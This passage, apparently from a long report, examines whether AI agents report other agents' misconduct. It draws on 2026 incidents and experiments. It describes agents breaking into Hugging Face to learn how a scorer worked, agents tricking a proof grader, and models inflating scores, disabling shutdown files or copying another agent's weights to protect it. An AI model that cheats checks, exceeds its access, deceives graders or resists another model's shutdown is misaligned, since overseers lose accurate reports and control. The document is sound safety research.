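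Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular said it told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic ran its search at about the same time, and it is unclear from the two accounts whether Irregular or one of its clients noticed the problem first. Either way, about two months passed between the intrusions in May and the warnings.

Only Irregular could see the whole pattern. Each developer had records of its own model, so each could reasonably have treated the incident as its own problem. To the public, the separate announcements looked like four companies independently losing control of four models, but Constantin argues that much of the alarm was about one supplier's faulty test environment. The distinction affects what a regulator should do, because inspecting Irregular might have prevented all of the intrusions, whereas restricting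 one developer would have left the others exposed.

Journalists had linked three of the companies to Irregular by early August, but Irregular did not publicly connect all four until after Google's confirmation. Confidentiality may have prevented it from speaking about one client while another was still silent. It also had a reason not to draw attention to its own mistake, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more.

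A shared evaluator also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance of making a serious configuration error that affects all its clients. If four developers use separate evaluators, there is a 34% chance that at least one is affected and a 0.01% chance that all four are. If they share one, there is a 10% chance that all four are affected and a 90% chance that none is. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 in both cases.

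Sharing therefore doesn't increase the expected number of these errors, and one correction can fix them all. But some harms grow faster than the number of failures. If a shared test for biological weapons misses a dangerous ability, every developer may release a model with that ability, and they will have no other evaluator's results to make them doubt the test.

Because Irregular had made the mistake itself, reporting the models also meant reporting itself. An evaluator that reports only A certainly risks one client's business, whereas one that admits a fault in its own tests may lose all its clients. A self-interested evaluator will admit the fault only if it expects to lose more when somebody else discovers it. Anthropic could discover Irregular's mistake because it had the records of its models' runs. Clients that keep and search such records can check their evaluator, much as the engineers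 in Gujarat checked the auditors.

The disclosures also led others to examine or change their tests. METR did an initial scan of its own evaluations and announced on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties during them (METR, 2026). Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Newsquawk (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to review the scope and safeguards of outside testing. These steps didn't require anyone to accuse a rival, but every company that searched its records risked finding something embarrassing.

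Irregular informed the developers, who then decided when to tell the public, so Google could stay silent until a newspaper asked. When an evaluator reports only to its clients, the companies with the most to lose from publication decide whether to publish.

A disclosure deadline agreed in advance, like Project Zero's for software flaws, would take that decision away from the client. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* partly does this by keeping Transluce free to publish, though it tells the developer about serious flaws before the public when the warning is likely to reduce harm. The policy follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to have a public policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. The restrictions on Transluce at OpenAI show that a confidential agreement can still limit an evaluator's freedom to publish, so the deadline would have to be in the contract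 that gives the evaluator access.

The deadline would also have to cover the evaluator's own mistakes. If Irregular's contracts had required a public notice within 30 days of telling its clients, the common cause would have been disclosed by the end of August. The notice could have described the fault without naming any developer or revealing anything about the developers' models.

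## What AI agents did when other agents misbehaved

AI agents that work side by side can see one another misbehave as it happens, whereas an outside evaluator usually learns of misconduct afterwards. The agents also don't risk losing a client by reporting it, as an evaluator may. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a thousand agents used a message board full of plans for cheating and hacking, and investigators found none that alerted a human.

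### Silence on the message board

OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. According to METR, an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

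METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly took part.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, for agents that had considered telling a human about other agents' hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, or fewer than one in 200. None of them told a human.

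These few agents gave different reasons for not reporting. One wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided that it wasn't its task. Another remarked that it had no user to notify, and a third believed that it couldn't contact anyone outside. Neither of these last two looked for a way to report, though they might have found one, since agents had already gained internet access and one had discovered a set of email credentials.

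Some agents treated the board as the authority. One saw a private key that another agent had presumably exposed in a log, and asked the board for urgent containment. Its warning went to other agents, many of them involved in the attack, rather than to anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face.

The agents occasionally restrained one another. The agent with the email credentials considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. METR thinks the agent that objected probably took part in the attack too. Boyd and Richerson warn that a group can enforce almost any rule, which seems to apply here, since these agents respected a ban on an unwanted email while they were breaking into a company.

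At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it but didn't tell a human, which made it a second-order free-rider in the strict sense.

METR noticed no agents free-riding on others' efforts to cheat, although theory predicts that they would. A reliable way to fool the scorer would have been a public good for the agents, since one agent's discovery could help all the others, so each had a reason to leave the hard work to someone else. Instead, agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that were almost certain to make them fail. Several volunteers believed they had already spoilt their own chances, and other agents pressured those who hesitated. One agent did put its own score first and abandoned a planned experiment as too risky.

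About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and a researcher told METR that their training had included some collaboration with other agents. Either fact might explain why the agents treated one another less like rivals than companies do. Some agents accepted much larger losses to help others cheat than they would have faced for reporting, so it's unlikely that they kept quiet because they had too much to lose.

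### How reliable the count is

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

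METR acknowledges that the agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so they may have described its conduct too kindly. METR found no case of them lying but couldn't rule it out.

The search for agents that considered reporting returned ten results, some of them false alarms, which is why METR gives a range. Nobody knows how many real cases the search missed, but even if it missed half, the true number would be at most 12 in 1,300, which is under 1%. The finding that no agent contacted a human is probably more reliable, because contacting someone is an action that the transcript should record, whereas an agent might consider reporting in a single line or without writing anything down. The agents' reasons for not contacting a human are much less certain,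 because they come from an AI's summary of a handful of cases.

### Agents that refuse to take part

Most of the agents on the board were accomplices, which might be enough to explain their silence. But in two later experiments, agents that refused to do anything harmful also often failed to report harmful behaviour.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, with one as chief executive and the rest as specialists. All agents in an organisation shared the same reward. The researchers then tested versions of the model from different stages of training in three scenarios based on the July incident. In these scenarios, the agents could seize control from humans, join a cyberattack or sign a doctored safety report.

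No agent seized control or joined the attack, and at every stage at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign the report. But reporting to humans declined persistently during training in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, and in the third scenario it fell and then recovered.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents reported less because their training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments don't isolate that cause. They also didn't train a comparable model to work alone, so the decline might have come from further training of any kind rather than from the shared reward. The model is well below the frontier, and larger models may behave differently.

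The second experiment tested something close to the excuse that reporting wasn't the agent's task. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simple jobs, such as checking a reservation on a simulated public board. The page they read also contained a message from one AI to another. In the harmful versions, the message asked the other AI to do something like cancel the booking and hide the change. Half the messages were in plain English and half in a simple letter-substitution code. In some sessions, the user also asked the model to mention any messages it found addressed to other AI agents.

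The table shows how many of 128 sessions of each kind led the model to tell its user about a message to another AI.

| Message | User didn't ask for reports | User asked for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain English | 16 | 127 |
| Harmless, plain English | 2 | 116 |
| Harmful, in code | 0 | 70 |
| Harmless, in code | 2 | 70 |

Models had a tool for notifying the user in every session, so a visible channel was evidently not enough by itself. When the message was easy to read, whether models reported it depended almost entirely on one sentence from the user. Of the four models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported harmful messages in plain English unprompted, which it did 16 times. In another 20 sessions, models mentioned a message without saying that it was for another AI.

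Guey and colleagues checked the models' private notes to see whether models that stayed silent had understood the harmful messages they read. They confirmed 37 cases in which the model understood a harmful message and said nothing about it. Only 11 of these came from ordinary sessions, all with messages in plain English. The other 26, seven of them with messages in code, came from extra sessions in which the model had instructions to write down who the text was addressed to and what request it contained, which may have drawn its attention to the message. In one of the ordinary sessions, Gemini 3 Flash noted that the message was a request for another AI to publish a private filename and that it would not comply. It then answered the user's question correctly without mentioning the request.

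Asking for reports may also produce false ones. In 128 sessions with no planted message, the same request led to seven apparent reports. If all seven were false alarms, and one session in a hundred contained a harmful message, only about 15% of reports would be true. The experiment used invented AI accounts and one kind of code, so the rates could be quite different among agents that interact with one another.

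### Whistleblowers in a mathematics contest

Agents have sometimes complained in large numbers about other agents. In September 2026 Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on 71 mathematical problems. An automatic grader checked their proofs. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and had not planned to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

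The agents could post on a public board, write to one another privately and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that passed the grader. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would earn no credit. After about an hour they had solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found that it could trick the grader into accepting a proof of something trivial in place of the real problem. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents studied and copied them. In 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

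Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' division of the agents into four groups.

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working and never noticed |

The agents that switched to cheating did so partly because nobody punished the first cheats. One thought the warning in its instructions appeared to be a bluff. Competition also mattered, because each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof. An honest agent could work on a proof for a long time and lose the problem to an agent that cheated in almost no time.

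Most agents never noticed the misbehaviour, so the 24% understates how willing they were to object. Of the 38 that did notice, 24 (63%) became whistleblowers. The four groups don't include one for agents that noticed, stayed honest and kept quiet, so the researchers may have counted a few quiet refusals as whistleblowing. Even so, the contrast with the agents on OpenAI's message board is large.

One whistleblower, an agent called prover-beta, examined the proofs in the library, warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports demanding that the cheats be disqualified, and stopped work until the contest was fair again. Another, prover-rho, reproduced the trick to make sure it worked, declined to use it, and posted a public warning. A third, prover-phi, asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, also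 suggested repairs to the grader.

None of this stopped the cheating. The agents filed bug reports through a feedback tool that they believed reached the organisers, but nobody read the reports until the run was over. Clark quotes the researchers as explaining that the agents also couldn't dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. In the terms of the earlier models, the chance that the authority would act in time was zero, so even a report with no downside for the reporter would have achieved nothing.

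The agents that objected sacrificed little, however. The boycotters gave up their chance of solving further problems, and prover-rho left the contest altogether, but the cheats were about to take all the remaining problems anyway. Neither The Next Web nor Clark describes any retaliation. The case therefore shows that agents may complain when it takes them some time, but not whether they would risk failing a task that they could otherwise complete.

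Prover-phi wrongly guessed that the researchers had planted the flaw to test the agents' honesty, and an agent that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. It is also unclear how typical the run was. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, but does not say whether the share of whistleblowers was similar.

### Why one group complained and the other did not

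The two groups of agents had different reasons to object to cheating.

| | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one agent's cheating on the others | Could help them, since the same trick might work for all | Took problems away from honest agents |
| Channel for complaints | None that they noticed | A feedback tool that nobody was reading |
| Messages between agents | Forbidden | Encouraged |
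| Honest work | Often could not succeed | Had solved 37 of the 71 problems |
| Main victim | An outside company | Honest agents in the same contest |
| Model | Mostly an internal OpenAI model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Complained to humans | None found | Some of the 24% that objected |

In DeepMind's contest, an honest agent stood to gain from complaining, because a successful complaint might have reopened the problems, and the feedback tool made complaining easy. On OpenAI's board, a report would probably have hurt the reporter by ending the search for a cheat it wanted for itself. The agents there also saw no easy way to report.

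Two uncontrolled cases can't establish this interpretation. The groups differed in their model, their training and the kind of work they did, and any of these might explain the result. The figures also come from different methods. DeepMind's researchers sorted 100 agents into groups, while METR relied on an AI to search a much larger and messier record.

Self-interest also explains some of the facts poorly. OpenAI's agents gave up their own scores to help one another, and prover-rho could gain nothing by leaving the contest. Prover-beta told others that they had been "swindled", which sounds more like anger at unfair treatment than a calculation about the remaining problems. Rivalry might therefore encourage agents to complain because it makes cheating look unfair, even if they expect to gain nothing.

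A better test would run the same model several times and change one rule at a time. For example, if several agents could earn credit for the same problem, cheating would no longer hurt the honest ones. If just as many agents still complained, rivalry would not be the reason. Removing the feedback tool would show whether agents look for another way to complain.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

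Some companies have one agent supervise or grade another, much as a paid monitor would. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) describes experiments on whether such an agent does its job honestly when the result could get the other agent shut down. The researchers call the tendency to protect the other agent "peer-preservation".

A follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios. In one, a model working for a fictional company grades 20 answers from another agent. The company shuts down any agent that scores below 80%, and an accurate grade would put this agent below that threshold. In a second scenario, the model can also edit the file that controls the shutdown. In a third, the company is about to close a server, and the model has to move recent files off it and leave older ones behind, including the other agent's weights (the numbers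 that make up a trained model).

Nobody asks the model to protect the other agent. It only has a stored memory of how the two got on in earlier games of trust. Their relationship is scored 9.5 out of 10 if they cooperated well and 2.1 if they did not.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports experiments in which all eight models tested protected another agent at least some of the time. They inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights to another server, and some behaved honestly only when they believed people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights in up to 97%.

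Claude Haiku 4.5 more often objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to the other agent's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal disrupts the company's work, but unlike an inflated score, it doesn't mislead the people in charge.

The inflated scores resemble the false readings reported by auditors in Gujarat, but those auditors depended on the factories for their fees, while the models had nothing obvious to gain. Models also protected an agent more strongly, and were less likely to assess it honestly, when the two had cooperated well. In experiments with people, by contrast, groups that stayed together enforced their rules more successfully than groups of strangers.

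Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models do this. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm learnt in safety training, and a real preference for keeping other models running. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Song said that her team's instructions contained no such language. The instructions did tell the models that they would have no chance to ask for clarification, which may have discouraged some from raising a concern before acting.

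Independent researchers later repeated parts of the experiments with five of the eight models. Most of the effects went in the same direction, and the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash, which had produced the 99.7% figure, differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again, perhaps because Google had changed it. The general tendency therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

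Another version of the same experiment replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The four models in this version protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. This counts against the idea that AI models are loyal to each other, and suggests that they are more generally reluctant to give low scores that will hurt someone. Whatever the reason, a company that relies on one agent to assess another would receive a false report.

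The experiments mostly concern poor performance, and a model that shields another model that performs poorly might still report one that was hacking a company. The case of OpenAI's agents comes closest to testing this, but those agents had their own reasons not to report.

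## Designing agents and platforms that report misconduct

Researchers can change one rule at a time in controlled games, which they could not do in the incidents of 2026. They can also reduce an agent's payoff when it enforces a rule, and see whether agents that behave well leave enforcement to others.

### Sanctions among artificial agents

The earliest work used simulated agents that learnt by trial and error. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to enforce a ban on eating poisonous berries. The agents learnt faster when a second rule banned a harmless berry, because they had more offences to practise punishing. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents that observed every punishment in their group, learnt to predict what the group disapproved of, and punished accordingly. Norms emerged, but the designers had given the agents a motive to punish, so the work doesn't show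 whether agents would enforce a norm without one.

Language models have no such built-in motive. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment for them. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then put up to 20 tokens into its group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token either to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one.

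| Player | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. In one case, its stated reason was that this would maximise its own payoff. All these models are old, and o1-preview played only one game, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

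The results provide little evidence about second-order free-riding. o1-mini usually avoided the group with sanctions, but it also kept its tokens, which makes it an ordinary free-rider. GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions and hardly ever punished, as a second-order free-rider would. But none of its copies gave five tokens or fewer, so it had no extreme free-riders to punish. Every model rewarded more often than it punished. Rewarding is less wasteful for the group, since a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four.

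Punishment may not improve cooperation among models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models, on Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter's four-player game. The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, although the largest did the opposite. Teo considers this pattern tentative because it changed with the wording of the instructions.

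Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, blame second-order free-riding for the failure of a rule that let traders punish cheats. Their 18 traders, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one good and needed two others. A trader could accept a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The researchers told the traders to care only about their own earnings and added scripted cheats from round 51. Ng and Shen tested eight sets of rules for 200 rounds each. When traders could pay one unit to take three from a cheat, the honest ones earned 685 units on average, the lowest result under any of the eight. With no enforcement, they earned 1,209.

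Ng and Shen's conclusion that each trader left the punishing to others can't fully explain the gap, because traders who never punished should have done about as well as traders who couldn't. But the traders who could punish were already far behind after 50 rounds, by 189 units to 318, before any scripted cheat had arrived. They may have wasted units punishing one another or become reluctant to trade. Ng and Shen also ran each set of rules only once, so chance may account for some of the gap.

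Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer that someone else enforce them. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed rules for their group. The agents often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

### When a report takes one more sentence

Reporting can take an agent much less effort than punishing. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the instructions, so honest code would always fail it. In 140 of the teams, a scripted fourth member said that it had faked its result and that everyone did so. Each agent finished by writing a report to its user, where it could mention the confession.

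Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the cheat in 87% to 97% of their reports, while the other five models did so in 0% to 20%. One of those five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never read the confession, because it submitted its work as soon as its tests passed.

The two Claude models never cheated, while the other five usually did. An agent that leaves a test failing has to explain why, and can easily add that a teammate faked the same test, whereas an agent that has cheated would draw attention to its own conduct by reporting someone else's. Most failures to report in this experiment therefore came from agents that had also cheated, rather than from second-order free-riders, which follow the rules but leave the reporting to others.

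Reporting is less attractive when the offender can retaliate. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents running a Grok model, chosen because an earlier Grok town had been exceptionally violent. Agents could rob, threaten or punch one another, and victims and witnesses could report the offender. Even when agents could report from anywhere, they reported only about a third of crimes. Offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

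A one-third reporting rate was slightly too low to deter a self-interested offender. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that threatening another agent gained the offender 80 points of influence and that a proven report took away 210. If every report led to proof, threats would stop benefiting the offender once agents reported more than 38% of them. If proof depended on witnesses, who established about 49% of such cases, agents would have to report 78%. But no penalty in the game seemed to deter one agent, which was instructed to stir up conflict. It committed 86% of the crimes and typically offended again within an hour of simulated time after a sanction.

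### Paying agents to report

Agents could be more willing to report misconduct if they were rewarded for it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes a bounty pool for agents that report others for colluding. The pool pays an agent once a person or an automated overseer has confirmed its report. The same arrangement could cover other kinds of misconduct.

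Let R be the bounty, v the chance that the check confirms the report, and F the penalty if the check rejects it. Let c be what the agent loses on its own task by spending part of its budget of time and computing power on the report. An agent that cares only about its score reports if

v × R > c + (1 − v) × F,

which means that v must be greater than (c + F)/(R + F).

Suppose the bounty is 10 points and the penalty 5. Preparing a report uses a fifth of the agent's budget, which lowers its expected score on its own task by 2 points. The agent will report if it estimates the chance of confirmation at above 7/15, or about 47%. Inventing an accusation takes less work, and the table assumes that it lowers the score by only half a point.

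| Report | Chance of confirmation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| True, with strong evidence | 90% | 6.5 |
| Probably mistaken | 40% | −1 |
| True, but nobody reads it | 0% | −2 |
| Invented | 10% | −4 |
| Invented, with no penalty for rejection | 10% | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, an agent can gain by inventing accusations, even though the check catches nine in ten of them. A penalty of just over half a point would be enough to stop this. If the check accepted half of all invented accusations, the penalty would have to exceed 9 points, which would also deter honest agents with moderately good evidence from reporting.

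The court in Ng and Shen's market shows how poorly chosen payoffs can discourage reports. A complaint cost 1 unit, a successful one brought 3 in compensation, and a rejected one cost another 2. By the condition above, complaining is profitable only if the chance of success is over 60%. The court checked complaints against a public record of trades, so a trader whose partner had really cheated should have won nearly every time. Traders still seldom used the court. They may have overestimated the risk of rejection, or a profit of 2 units may not have seemed worth the trouble.

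The condition also leaves out the effort of looking for misconduct. If an agent loses 0.2 points each time it checks another agent's work and gains 6.5 for strong evidence, checking raises its expected score only when more than about 3% of checks find such evidence. Agents therefore have less reason to check each other as their behaviour improves. Auditors paid for each failure they find have the same problem in Bova and colleagues' model. A platform could plant some violations so that there is always something to find.

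A bounty also has no effect on an agent whose training and instructions don't lead it to seek the reward. Asking ordinary assistants to report may work better. In Guey and colleagues' experiment, models reported almost every harmful message in plain English once the user had asked them to. Bounties may be more useful during training, where rewards directly shape what a model does. Zarov and colleagues suspected that their agents reported less and less because training never rewarded reporting, and adding a bounty would be a simple way to test this.

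### False reports against rivals

Competing agents can gain from false reports even if nobody pays them to report. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that marketed products, ran rival chatbot services or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were "bad". In one version, the researchers made them bad by training them on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the tasks. At first, any report removed its target from the game.

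Nobody had taught the badly trained agents to misuse reports, but in the marketing and chatbot games they used reports to get rid of competitors. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. A fisher that takes too much leaves less for everybody, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders. But bad agents told to win at all costs made many false reports even in the fishing game.

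Ye and Steinhardt then tried several remedies. Having a small language model check each report helped in all 12 combinations of game and bad agent. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked very well against the most determined abusers. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake, and in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random.

The most dependable remedy gave each agent a reliability score. If t is the number of its reports that a check has confirmed and f the number that a check has rejected, the score is

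(2 + t) ÷ (3 + t + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how severely the score treats rejected reports. A new agent starts at two thirds. Each report adds its author's score to a running total for the target, and the platform checks the target only when the total reaches two thirds. A new agent's word is therefore enough to start a check.

If k is 3, one rejected report cuts an agent's score to a third, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to regain its original score. After two rejected reports, it needs 18. After one mistake, an honest agent's next report still counts if another agent supports it, but an agent that regularly lies soon loses its influence. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, the bad agents never tried to deceive the model that checked the reports, as a more capable agent might.

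### Agents that share a bounty

Two agents could also take turns breaking a rule and reporting each other for the bounty. Idowu and colleagues list this as a risk of rewarding reports. With a bounty of 10 points, the pair gains if the offender's penalty and the pair's other losses total less than 10. The penalty should therefore be larger than the bounty, and the offender must be unable to escape it. Preventing escape is harder with software than with people, because an owner can delete a penalised agent and start a copy under another name.

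Deposits would help deter agents from staging collusion to collect a reward, and would help keep restarts from cancelling penalties. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme for groups of robots in which each agent pays a deposit before it starts work. An agent that exposes collusion receives the deposits of those it reports. If all the agents involved staged the collusion together, the group gains nothing, because the reward comes from its own members' deposits. Restarting an agent doesn't recover its deposit.

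The scheme also hides the reporter, which appears to pay the same penalty as the agents it exposed but recovers the money through its reward. This would make retaliation harder, but only when the reporter had taken part in the collusion.

### Observers with no stake in the task

A platform could instead assign monitoring to separate agents. Idowu and colleagues describe "shadow agents", which can read other agents' messages and records but don't take part in the task. Monitoring therefore doesn't distract them from other work, and they have no rivals to remove by reporting them. However, they need their own computing power, and if they earn points only for finding misconduct, they have a reason to report harmless behaviour too. Scoring them on a mixture of planted violations and harmless cases would also reward them for leaving the harmless cases unreported.

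Observers with no stake in the outcome may still be dishonest, since models have inflated other agents' scores with nothing obvious to gain. Observers built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of such agents behaving alike, including an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a program.

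If three observers each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given violation only 0.8% of the time. But if they run on the same model and half of each observer's misses come from a blind spot in that model, all three will miss just over 10% of violations, and adding more copies cannot bring the figure below 10%. Idowu and colleagues recommend using models from different developers, which should help, though these may also share blind spots if their training data overlap.

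How observers combine what they know also matters. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to single members favoured the right one. Groups running its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If observers had to vote before reporting, the one that saw the violation might be outvoted. It would be safer for each observer to report separately and for the recipient to compare the reports.

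### A channel that someone reads

Somebody has to be responsible for reading reports and able to act on them quickly. The reporting channel must also be easy to reach. In an earlier version of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime. They reported 16% of crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 4% when a signed record of every action provided the proof. Once they could report from anywhere, both figures rose to about a third.

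Agents may raise problems more often when they know that a person will read their messages. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor would read the team chat, expecting this to discourage agents from discussing their tasks, which the instructions forbade. The share of agents that did so instead rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the messages pointed out the faulty test, and a dozen addressed the team lead. Some agents seem to have treated the auditor as someone they could tell about problems. The announcement did not reliably change how often agents reported the teammate that cheated.

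A channel also needs evidence that its reader can check. In the town, the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. (Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the signed record, so they had an interest in the result, but the team registered its plans in advance and published every run.)

Whoever judges the reports must also be honest. In the last of these experiments, the agents belonged to three organisations. One organisation, which the researchers programmed to cheat, ran the town and judged the reports. It let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 false reports that it had its agents make. The other two organisations' agents kept using the channel, making three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, so heavy use doesn't prove that a channel is fair. When each organisation could check the signed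 records for itself, none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

A platform doesn't need reports of misconduct that it can block. When the town's software blocked crimes, none occurred. In Ng and Shen's most successful market, a neutral mediator completed both sides of a trade so that neither trader could cheat. Honest traders earned 29% more than they did with no enforcement. But a platform can block only what its designers can define in advance. It can block a command to steal, for example, but it can't easily recognise a misleading safety report, so it still depends on an agent to notice one.

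### Should agents report at all?

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, argues that an agent can have a duty to pass on evidence of severe wrongdoing by the company that made or runs it. Companies know far more about their products than users do, and AI systems process more data than people could check. For example, websites have collected personal data from visitors who refused consent. An agent that handled consent could notice this and tell the company. If nothing changed, it could go to an auditor and finally to users and regulators.

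Slavkovik and colleagues want agents to report misconduct through authorised channels rather than email journalists or the police on their own initiative. Reports would go first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. An agent could skip the first step in an emergency, and a case would move to the next step if the company failed to act. An institution would screen each report and replace the reporter's identity with a pseudonym. An agent that disclosed secrets outside these channels could face a sanction.

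Privacy is the most obvious objection. Earlier researchers imagined a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police, and a speaker that overhears a terrorist plot. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong protection for what happens in the home, and treat reports about users as rare exceptions to a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's. They want governments to define those exceptions.

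Errors are a greater problem for software than for people because software can have far more conversations. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day and wrongly alerted the authorities in one in 100,000, it would make 1,000 false accusations daily. Sending reports to compliance staff first would catch many of these errors, but it would also warn a guilty company. It is also unclear who would be liable for a wrongful report, and attackers might use a reporting channel to extract confidential information.

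Even accurate reporting could damage users' trust. People who think their assistant may inform on them will tell it less, including when they need advice about how to put something right. A company that builds such an assistant could lose customers to one that doesn't. The company would also have to spend money developing a feature that might expose its own conduct, so few companies are likely to build one unless the law requires it.

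These objections are weaker when an agent reports another agent. Slavkovik and colleagues call this the hardest case to argue because they were unsure how much one agent learns about another. The incidents later in 2026 showed that agents can see a great deal of one another's misconduct. An agent that tells its own user or operator that another agent has deleted a test doesn't betray their confidence, and if it is mistaken, someone loses a few minutes checking.

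Privacy also matters when the reporting agent and the agent it reports work for different people. Suppose a travel agency's agent finds that an airline's agent is inventing bookings. The records that prove it may contain other passengers' names and passport numbers. The agency's agent could describe what happened and say where the records are, leaving the airline or a regulator to open them.
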